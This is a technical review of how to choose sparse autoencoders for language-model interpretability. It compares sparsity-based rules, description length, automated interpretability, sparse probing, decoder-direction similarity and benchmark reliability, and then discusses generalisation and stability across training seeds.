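A sweep might produce ten SAEs, each sparser than the last but with a higher error, so a plot of error against L0 does not determine which one to use. Researchers have proposed several other criteria, but these measure different things and often lead to different choices.

### Rules based on sparsity and fit

The rule that takes the least computation uses only the plot. It selects the SAE that lies furthest below a straight line between the two ends of the curve. This point is the knee, chosen in the hope that additional active latents would add little accuracy.

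Choosing the autoencoder at the knee of the error–L0 curve makes sense if the curve has a real corner, but Cunningham and colleagues found none in their early sweep. On a smooth curve, the knee depends largely on where the sweep begins and ends. Suppose the error is c/L0 for a constant c, and the sweep runs from L0 = a to L0 = b. The line between the ends has a slope of −c/(ab), and the curve has a slope of −c/L0². The knee is the point where the gap between the line and the curve is widest, which is where these slopes are equal, at L0 = √(ab). A sweep from 20 to 200 therefore has its knee at 63, while a sweep from 20 to 1,000 has it at 141, with the same model and the same kind of SAE. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line and has no knee.

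Many researchers fix a target L0 in advance. This makes comparisons between types of SAE fair, and it keeps the number of latents per token low enough for a person to read through. Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 to 200 as the usual range, chosen because earlier work found the most interpretable latents there. But the best value should depend on the model, the layer and the width, so a target copied from another SAE may be wrong.

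Under a third rule, the researcher decides how much the language model's loss may rise when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, then picks the sparsest SAE within that limit. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain the model's behaviour, because an SAE that ruins the model's predictions leaves much of that behaviour unexplained.

The limit works better for rejecting bad SAEs than for choosing among decent ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that most types of SAE recovered nearly the same share of the loss at L0 values between 100 and 500. Wider SAEs generally recovered more, so a strict limit favours them, although absorption also rose with width. Mixing features lowers the error below the true L0, so the sparsest SAE within the limit may meet it by mixing features.

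### Description length

The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied it to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024).

In a simplified count, describing one activation requires a list of the active latents and the strength of each. If k of M latents are active, there are "M choose k" possible lists, so specifying one takes log₂(M choose k) bits. In the table, each strength takes 8 bits, and all latents are assumed to be equally common.

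| Width | L0 | Bits for the list | Bits for the strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 50 | 486 | 400 | 886 |
| 65,536 | 40 | 481 | 320 | 801 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 30 | 8 | 38 |

Unlike L0, this count penalises width, because each active latent takes more bits to identify in a larger dictionary. If the first two SAEs reconstruct equally well, the wider one gives the shorter description. The last row is close to a lookup table with a latent for every activation, which explains nothing. It has the shortest description by a wide margin unless the description also includes the dictionary itself.

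Description lengths can be compared fairly only between SAEs with about the same reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that description length cannot choose an L0 at a given width, because the error changes with every step of the sweep. It could still help researchers choose between widths if they first tune each SAE to the same error. But it would not protect against absorption. If the latent for "short" has absorbed "starts with S", the dictionary uses one fewer active latent on that word, so its description is shorter.

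### Automated interpretability

In the version of automated interpretability that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model describes a latent from examples that activate it. The model then receives new passages, some random and some that activate the latent at various strengths, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged by default over 1,000 randomly chosen latents.

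The test favours latents with simple, consistent triggers. Lower L0 and greater width often raised the score. But the average can be high even if the dictionary has no latent for an important concept, because the test covers only the latents that exist. A few odd exceptions caused by absorption will also lower the score very little if the test passages rarely include them.

The score doesn't depend on the decoder either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The interpretability score was 0.790 both before and after. A good description therefore lets us predict when a latent fires, but not how steering with its direction would affect the model.

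### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts from concepts that people have labelled, such as positive sentiment. For each concept, it ranks latents by the difference between their average activations on examples with and without the concept. It then trains a simple classifier on the top k latents, usually between one and five, and measures its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single latent nearly matches the concept.

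This is closer to what most users want from an SAE, but it covers only concepts that someone has labelled. In SAEBench, the scores fell in a narrow range and differed little between types of SAE, although every SAE did better than a probe on the same number of raw residual-stream entries.

The classifier also learns its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires weakly on many irrelevant inputs can still score well. As a result, the test penalises a high L0 too little. Like automated interpretability, the test does not evaluate the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions, accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857, a change well within the noise.

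### Similarity between decoder directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a criterion that needs neither labels nor a second language model. If latents mix correlated features, many of them will contain some of the same features, so their decoder directions should be more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions and average the absolute values:

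c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

With five orthogonal features and correct latents, c_dec is 0. If the other four latents each also contain the first feature, at a fifth of the weight of their own, their similarity is 0.20 to the first latent and 0.04 to each other, so c_dec, the average over the ten pairs, is 0.10. If the mixing is negative, the similarities to the first latent become −0.20, but c_dec is still 0.10 because taking absolute values keeps them from cancelling the positive ones.

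In the synthetic data with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, using 500 million tokens and three random seeds at each L0, and tested the SAEs on more than 100 sparse probing tasks.

On layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the curve of c_dec against L0 had a clear minimum, much as in the synthetic data. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec was steep at low L0 but nearly flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat part. Both curves had an elbow near an L0 of 200, just above the steep part, and sparse probing performance peaked near the same L0. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs trained on a billion tokens, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU.

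Because some of the minima are broad, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider c_dec better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than at finding the exact optimum. They also report that it tracks sparse probing less well at high L0. They recommend it as one signal among several, and think it is most useful where no labelled concepts exist, as in models of biology or chemistry. The researcher still has to train a whole sweep to see the curve.

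A lower c_dec is not always better, for two further reasons. Related features may have similar directions in the model itself, in which case a correct dictionary would not have the lowest possible c_dec. Because c_dec is an average, it can also hide gross redundancy. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would give a c_dec of about 0.017, while a dictionary of 32,768 latents that repeated the same 2,304 perpendicular directions about 14 times each would give 0.0004, even though most of its latents would be copies.

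An elbow shares some of a knee's weaknesses, since its position depends partly on the range and scale of the plot. Sparse probing, which uses the encoder and human labels, makes 200 more convincing because it peaks near that value in both models.

### Why SAEBench suggests a lower L0

Karvonen and colleagues reached a different recommendation. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M had L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and the best level depended on the task:

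- A lower L0 often helped automated interpretability.
- A higher L0 improved reconstruction, reduced absorption and raised the scores on RAVEL, the test of editing single facts.
- Sparse probing and the removal of spurious cues from a classifier sometimes worked best in between.

They describe an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise across all the measures.

Much of the gap between this range and 200 arises because the two groups had different aims. Karvonen and colleagues looked for a sparsity level that does fairly well on everything, including readability, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the level at which latents mix features least. Favouring readable latents lowers the compromise level, and the shuffled decoder shows that the readability score cannot detect mixing in the decoder directions.

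The probing tests also differ. Karvonen and colleagues focused on a single latent per concept and used five datasets by default. For layer 12, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show results for probes on 16 latents, which can perform well even when a concept is spread over several latents. However, the best single-latent results in SAEBench came from ReLU SAEs with a width of 65,000 and an L0 above 200, so not all of its probing evidence supports a lower L0.

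Width probably does not explain the gap. SAEBench's main results are for SAEs about twice as wide as those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. In the synthetic data, an SAE with fewer latents than features had its cleanest latents at a lower L0 than one with enough latents. On that evidence, SAEBench's wider SAEs should need a higher L0.

In SAEBench, SAEs with an L0 above 400 unexpectedly did better on RAVEL and on another test of whether latents separate concepts. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in each latent, which is close to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's explanation. For someone who mainly wants to steer a model or edit what it knows, these results are a reason to choose an L0 above the compromise range.

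### Whether better reconstruction means better features

Most new types of SAE have gained acceptance by reconstructing better at the same L0, but better reconstruction does not reliably come with better features.

In SAEBench, better reconstruction sometimes goes with better features. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered the least of the language model's loss, and they also scored worst on absorption, RAVEL and two other tests of how well an SAE separates concepts. Among the better types, the ranking changes from test to test. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and p-annealing SAEs, but Matryoshka SAEs led on most of the concept tests. Much worse reconstruction may therefore be a warning sign, but slightly better reconstruction is weak evidence of better features.

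Minegishi and colleagues tested whether SAEs separate the meanings of ambiguous words. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The shared word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For each sentence, they found the latent with the highest activation on that word. Ideally, both sentences have the same strongest latent if and only if the word means the same thing in both. On GPT-2 small, ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, which is the reverse of their usual order for reconstruction.

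This result is weaker than it looks. The paper does not state that the SAEs had the same L0, and the TopK SAEs used k = 96, 192 and 384, the last of which is well above the usual range. An appendix figure caption also contradicts the main text by ranking JumpReLU first.

The F1 score is a doubtful measure here, too. If an SAE's strongest latent responded to the word "space" in every sentence, the SAE would label every pair "same meaning", giving a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A public SAE for GPT-2 small scored only 0.73, and those for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.6. The published recall and accuracy imply that the GPT-2 SAE had the same strongest latent in more than 60% of the pairs with different meanings. A high F1 may therefore partly reflect latents that detect the word and ignore its meaning. The study gives good reason not to judge SAEs by error and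 L0 alone, but it is not good evidence that ReLU SAEs have better latents.

*SynthSAEBench* provides stronger evidence, because the true features are known and all the SAEs have matched L0. Matching Pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstructions, but Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern when they varied feature frequency, correlation strength and hierarchy depth. As correlations grew stronger, most SAEs explained more variance, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting features.

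The two intermediate types, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, performed almost equally well on both reconstruction and features. So reconstruction and feature performance are not always negatively correlated, but researchers cannot rely on their correlation when comparing very different designs.

Even when the true features are known, the best L0 depends on the measure. Chanin scored 35 SAEs on the same synthetic data, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Four of the five SAE types detected the presence of features best at the lowest L0, and Matryoshka SAEs did so at about 25–30. But the match between decoder directions and true features either rose gently with L0 or levelled off. A higher L0 makes latents fire when their features are absent, which worsens detection but not the decoder directions.

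The best SAE detected features with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the labelled features. The best SAE in a sweep can therefore still be less accurate than a supervised probe.

### Testing the benchmarks

If a benchmark score varies a lot by chance, choosing the SAE with the highest score is partly a lottery. Chanin examined six of SAEBench's metrics for this and other problems. Besides automated interpretability and RAVEL, they include two versions of sparse probing, one with five datasets and a later one with 113. The remaining two need some explanation:

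- *Spurious correlation removal (SCR)* starts with a classifier that has learned to use an irrelevant cue, such as gender when predicting profession. The test switches off the latents most associated with the cue and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.
- *Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)* switches off the latents that matter most for one class, such as one profession. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy for that class minus the average loss for the other classes.

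Chanin ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by more than about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

For the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, scored them at many points during training, and divided the spread between their average scores by the random fluctuation within each run. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than the noise. A harder version compared four very similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three seeds.

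For the third test, Chanin built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP and checked whether they ranked the 35 synthetic SAEs in the right order. The test could not include automated interpretability, which requires real text, or RAVEL, which requires a real language model.

| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chanin's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.008 | 5.4–6.6 | Report |
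| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.012 | Up to 4.2 | Report |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.004 | 2.6 | Report |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | 1.8 | Report |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 3.5–3.9 | Avoid |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.04 | 1.1–1.6 | Avoid |

(The smallest reliable differences for sparse probing are for five latents. The one for TPP follows from its rounded standard deviation.)

Sparse probing with 113 datasets performed best. The synthetic version also ranked SAEs fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 between accuracy with 16 latents and the match to the true directions. But accuracy on single features reached a ceiling, exceeding 0.99 for almost every SAE even though average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

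RAVEL's overall score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. The average is very stable between runs. The two parts vary much more, but apparently in opposite directions, so their errors largely cancel in the average. Chanin advises against using either part by itself.

Automated interpretability stays on the recommended list because repeated runs agree closely. But its ratio is 1.8, and Chanin also says that choosing between the four SAEs by a metric with a ratio below 2 is roughly the same as choosing at random.

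SCR failed most clearly on the synthetic data. With ten latents, an SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR's rank correlation with the match to the true directions was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. For TPP with ten latents, the correlation was about zero, and the smallest reliable difference was larger than the typical score of 0.025.

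Chanin also objects that both scores fall during training when the test switches off 50 or more latents. This is less conclusive, because the trend excludes the first 100 million tokens and because splitting or absorption could make an SAE genuinely worse at isolating concepts later in training. The synthetic results are harder to dismiss, although they depend on one benchmark, which Chanin helped to create.

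The verdict on SCR somewhat weakens the case in SAEBench for an L0 of 50 to 150, because SCR was one of the two measures that sometimes favoured a moderate L0. SCR was also one of the measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had their largest lead, but there is still a good case for them because they also led on sparse probing and RAVEL.

The comparison of four similar Matryoshka SAE designs may be the most relevant evidence for choosing between neighbouring SAEs in a sweep. Only seven of the 34 scores differed between designs by clearly more than chance would explain. Four of those seven scores measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL's overall score and the scores on the larger sparse probing test with one and five latents. On several of the remaining scores, the best design was different for each of the three training seeds. A researcher who trains one SAE per setting and picks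 the one with the highest score may just be picking a lucky seed.

### Random networks and random autoencoders

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* raised a more basic worry, that a metric might give good scores to SAEs trained on a network with random weights. One plausible reason is that a random network still carries information about which token it received. A latent that fires on the word "river" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

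Chanin tested a different control, a random SAE on a trained language model, with its threshold set to give the same L0 as the original SAE. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE on every metric, but not always by as much as one might expect:

| Metric | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.697 | 0.291 |

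Without the control, an interpretability score of 0.69 could be mistaken for a mediocre but meaningful result. Chanin also cites Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who report that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The results need not conflict, because a partly random baseline with some trained weights could do much better than a fully random one.

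All the SAEs in a sweep come from the same language model, so a metric that does not separate trained networks from random ones may still rank them correctly. However, a high score on that metric does not prove that the latents describe anything the model learned. A random control at each L0 would at least show how much of the score is achievable without training the SAE.

### A choice among three autoencoders

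Suppose a sweep on a model like Gemma-2-2B has produced three SAEs of equal width, with these invented results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50 | 200 | 600 |
| Rise in the language model's loss | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.786 | 0.806 | 0.803 |
| Average decoder similarity | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

Autoencoder A is the only one of the three in SAEBench's compromise range, and its latents are the easiest to describe. B is best on sparse probing, while C degrades the model least and has the lowest decoder similarity. The knee of the curve is at B, but this does not favour B because it is the only interior point. Description length cannot be used to choose between the SAEs because they do not reconstruct equally well.

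Some of these differences are too small to be reliable. B leads C on sparse probing by 0.003, less than the 0.008 that Chanin's test requires. A leads B on interpretability by 0.02, just above the threshold of 0.016, but Chanin found that the noise can differ by a factor of two between SAEs, so this lead may not be real either. B leads A on sparse probing by 0.02, which would be reliable even if the noise were twice as large.

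B and C have almost the same decoder similarity, as expected on the flat part of the curve. A's is clearly higher, which suggests that its L0 is too low and that its latents mix features. A's good interpretability score does not rule this out, because that score does not measure the decoder. A would also fail a requirement that the loss rise by no more than 0.1.

For most purposes, B is the best choice. It is much sparser than C, its latents are easier to describe, and C is not measurably better at representing labelled concepts. Someone tracing how the model produces a particular answer might prefer C, because the explanation would leave out less of the computation. A could be enough for finding texts about a topic, where it only matters whether a latent fires, but it would be a poor choice for steering.

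Before settling on B, the researcher should also train SAEs at L0 values of perhaps 120 and 300, with several seeds at each level. If the scores vary as much between seeds as between levels, the sensible choice is the sparsest SAE that meets the limit on the loss, because it leaves the fewest latents to read.

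## Whether sparser autoencoders generalise better

The scores in a sweep come from particular training runs, usually on one kind of text. A sparser SAE might still do better or worse than a denser one on new activations, on different text, or when retrained. The evidence differs for each of these cases.

### Held-out activations

When an SAE is trained in a single pass, every batch is new, so its training loss estimates its held-out loss and it can hardly overfit.

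Ghosh and colleagues trained their SAEs this way, and even their smallest training set contained far more numbers than the SAE had weights. An SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, has about 75 million encoder and decoder weights, while 5 million activations contain 11.5 billion numbers. An L1 SAE of this width recovered 99.3% of the language model's loss after training on 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. The comparison slightly favours the smaller training set, because at the same λ the SAE trained on it had an L0 of 1,400, compared with 1,290 for the SAE trained on the larger set.

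On held-out activations, a higher λ worsens the fit without any visible benefit. By contrast, the small image classifiers in which sparsity improved test accuracy had up to 4.7 million weights and only tens of thousands of images.

Rare features are more prone to overfitting. A feature that appears in one token in 100,000 occurs about 50 times in 5 million tokens, but its latent has 2,304 parameters in its decoder direction alone. The direction can end up including whatever else those 50 activations share by chance, with hardly any effect on the average error.

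SAEs often seem not to learn rare features at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. When the features differed in frequency, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of them and the other types recovered 7–9%, and almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Even when all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only three, although it explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered nearly all of them.

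SAEs trained on a single narrow task should overfit the most. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes such SAEs splitting one binary attribute, the order of two names in a sentence, into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small subset of the examples, and these subsets had no clear meaning. Latents from SAEs trained with different seeds or on different sentences resembled each other more than chance would explain, whereas overfitting alone should have produced unrelated latents. The paper's toy model also shows that the L1 loss can favour such splitting at any λ, even with unlimited data.

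### A bound on the language model's error

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) relates sparsity to the error of the language model itself on new text, which it bounds using an SAE. Bounds based on the number of parameters are useless for large models because they allow errors worse than random guessing.

The proof makes three assumptions:

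- The language model and the SAE are fixed before anyone draws the N test sequences, which are independent samples from one distribution.
- The loss has a maximum, B. Cross-entropy has none, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's predictions half and half with a uniform guess. For Gemma-2B, this caps the loss at about 19 bits per token.
- A pool of P latents, out of the SAE's m, contains every active latent on all but a fraction η of inputs.

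With probability at least 1 − δ, the language model's expected loss R then satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + ε̂ + ηB + B√((P ln(em/P) + ln(2/δ)) / 2N) + B√(ln(4/δ) / 2N)

Here R̂ is the measured loss when a reconstruction from the pool replaces the activation, and ε̂ is the average change in loss that the full SAE causes. The term ηB covers inputs that need latents outside the pool. The first square root accounts for the choice of pool. There are "m choose P" possible pools, and the logarithm of this number is at most P ln(em/P). The last term accounts for sampling error in ε̂.

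In the formula, m is the SAE's width. L0 does not appear in the formula and matters only indirectly. The pool must contain at least as many latents as one input can activate. A sparser SAE may use fewer latents overall, but it usually has a larger ε̂.

On Gemma-2B, with 64 active latents per token and 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for a random guess. Of this, 6.39 bits came from the measured loss and 6.49 from the penalty for the pool.

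The pool contained 15,985 of the 16,384 latents, so it was barely sparse. The formula overestimates the number of possible pools when P is this close to m. Choosing 15,985 latents to keep is the same as choosing 399 to drop, and counting the choices of which to drop lowers the logarithm from about 16,400 to at most 1,900 and the penalty from 6.49 bits to about 2.2. If the pool contains every latent, only one pool is possible and the penalty almost vanishes. In the range the experiments cover, a more exact count therefore gives larger pools a smaller penalty, which undermines the claim that a smaller pool of active latents gives a better guarantee.

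Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a tighter bound for a fixed model. By the same arithmetic, it would add only about 0.09 bits to the measured loss. They prefer their own bound because it connects the error to the structure of the model's representations. But the only information about the latents that the proof uses is which ones are active, so a dictionary full of absorbed or mixed features would receive the same guarantee if it reconstructed equally well from a pool of the same size.

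### Probes under difficult conditions

If latents match concepts, a classifier using a few of them should need fewer examples than one using raw activations, and should depend less on accidents of the training set. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Its SAE probes used sparse probing, which selects a subset of latents and fits a classifier to them, in this case a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The latents came from Gemma Scope SAEs applied to Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation at the last token of each text.

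The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all using raw activations. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

A new method can outperform others on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test scores of the two chosen methods. This doesn't work if the validation data are misleading, so for noisy labels and shifted inputs they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

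| Condition | What varied | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced examples) | Slightly lower average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted inputs | Altered test examples on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

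Under ordinary conditions, SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while width made almost no difference. For the tests with scarce data and imbalanced classes, Kantamneni and colleagues then used only the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths. That was a fair way to choose the SAEs most likely to do well, but it didn't test whether a sparser SAE would have done better with scarce data, where sparsity might help most. The test on shifted inputs used a single SAE with an L0 of 114.

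One latent shows how a probe can fail on shifted inputs. A latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences by itself with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The description was accurate but incomplete, because the latent had learned the English phrase and not the concept. A latent described as responding to laboratory equipment did slightly better on the French sentences, with an AUC of 0.65.

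Removing latents with irrelevant descriptions raised the AUC on shifted inputs by 0.02 for this task and 0.05 for another, but did not help on a third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so spurious latents were not the main problem.

One result suggests that a classifier using a single latent may be less affected by wrong training labels. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000, a majority vote of three language models differed from the original label for a quarter of the sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the corrected ones. On sentences with wrong labels, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text did better than a probe with 128 latents, which did much better than logistic regression on raw activations. But all three had about the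 same accuracy overall, so the single latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the correctly labelled sentences. A classifier with one input is limited in how closely it can fit its training labels, whether they are right or wrong.

### Other changes in the data

The clearest evidence in favour of sparsity comes from images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet and then fitted linear classifiers to their latents. On images from other distributions, these classifiers did better than classifiers fitted to the vision models' original outputs, except for ResNet. Classifiers fitted to the latents of SAEs trained with λ = 0 did about as well as those fitted to the original outputs. This suggests that sparsity produced the gain, since the SAEs with λ = 0 were also trained on ImageNet and had the extra latents.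 It does not explain the opposite result in language models.

Reconstruction also depends on how typical the training data are. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as far apart as possible. At 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the activation vectors in the spread-out samples were 29% longer than normal on average. SAEs trained on such samples recovered less of the language model's loss, though their latents scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons. Text length can also matter. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) cites a finding by Anders and Bloom that latents trained on one context length failed on longer contexts.

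Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that the share of inputs activating a latent outside the usual pool rose from under 1% to about 9% on Gemma-2B when the inputs were random tokens, an extreme case. An unusual set of active latents can therefore be a sign that the input is unfamiliar, which may be useful even if the latents are no longer reliable.

These results and the earlier finding that latents for answerability transferred unevenly between datasets give no general reason to expect a sparser SAE to generalise better to new data. They also do not establish a trade-off between sparsity and generalisation, because the language-model studies did not test SAEs that differ only in L0 on the same shifted data.

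### Agreement between training runs

Sparser SAEs do have an advantage when researchers repeat training with a new random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if a close match appears in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. The table gives their results for GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
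| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Within the L1 and TopK SAEs, a lower L0 gave more stable latents and a worse fit. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the overlap between TopK runs fell as k or the width increased. But the objective matters at least as much as the L0. JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 explained as much variance as TopK at an L0 of 80, with more stable latents and a third as many unstable ones. L1 SAEs were the most consistent across runs. This fits *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun et al., 2024), which reported that SAEs trained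 with an L1 penalty were robust to the seed.

Longer training reduces the unstable share only up to a point, and in the main TopK setting it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same latents as the data grow, but their proof assumes that the loss has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training finds it. The plateau suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails for some latents.

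Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to reproduce one way that SAE latents can differ between training runs. They generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run learned a different set.

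The shortage of matches after brief training may reflect too few optimisation steps more than a lack of data. At 5 million tokens, only 2% of the latents in one of Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs strictly matched the reference, but for 67% the encoder and decoder pointed to the same counterpart. Most latents were therefore moving towards an identifiable counterpart but were not yet close to it. The paper states that the number of optimisation steps was the same for all training sets, but also that each activation was used only once, in batches of 2,048, which would give about 2,400 updates at 5 million tokens and 244,000 at 500 million. These statements are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear whether the smaller runs had fewer updates.

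Changing the training text may also improve agreement across seeds. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training SAEs only on text that the language model generates itself. Gerasimov and colleagues cite it as evidence that this makes latents more stable.

Agreement between SAEs is informative because it rarely arises by chance. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritise consistency, reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents of TopK SAEs. This similarity also tracked how well the SAEs recovered the true features in the paper's synthetic data.

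Latents that recur across seeds can still be wrong. When an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, correlations between features make it mix them. Those correlations are the same for every seed, so separate runs could learn the same mixtures. Lowering the L0 until the runs agree would therefore be a risky way to choose it.

The trade-off between agreement and fit can also be avoided. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. The method requires training several SAEs first.

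### Penalising the weights

A cheaper way to increase agreement is to penalise the SAE's weights as well as its activations. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add

λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

to the loss, where each term is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Their decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, so in practice the penalty acts only on the encoder. It makes weights small but, unlike an L1 penalty, doesn't favour exact zeros.

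In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with three random seeds, the share of live latents that strictly matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35% as k increased from 40 to 320. The average automated interpretability score barely changed.

The penalty also left about 90% of the latents dead. At k = 40, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 live latents and the penalised one had 1,699. The overlap therefore rose from 2% to 35%, but the number of shared latents rose only from about 330 to about 600. The ordinary SAEs were also unusually inconsistent. Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of 42% on the somewhat larger Pythia-160M, so the penalty may partly be correcting a weakness of this training setup.

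Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from reaching a suitable dictionary size. This would fit the higher overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in narrower SAEs. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this explanation, but Jedryszek and Crook did not do so.

They also tested steering at k = 40. For each SAE, they sampled 300 live latents and added five times each latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it generated text from three prompts. A language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's description. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) with the ordinary SAE and in 72 of 555 (13.0%) with the penalised one.

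The second total is smaller because 115 of the 300 penalised latents had no valid description, so nobody could judge what steering with them should do. If those latents count as failures, the success rate is 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could be due to chance. The doubling holds only for latents with a valid description. That is still useful to someone who picks latents to steer with by their descriptions, but much less useful to someone who needs the dictionary to cover most of what the model represents.
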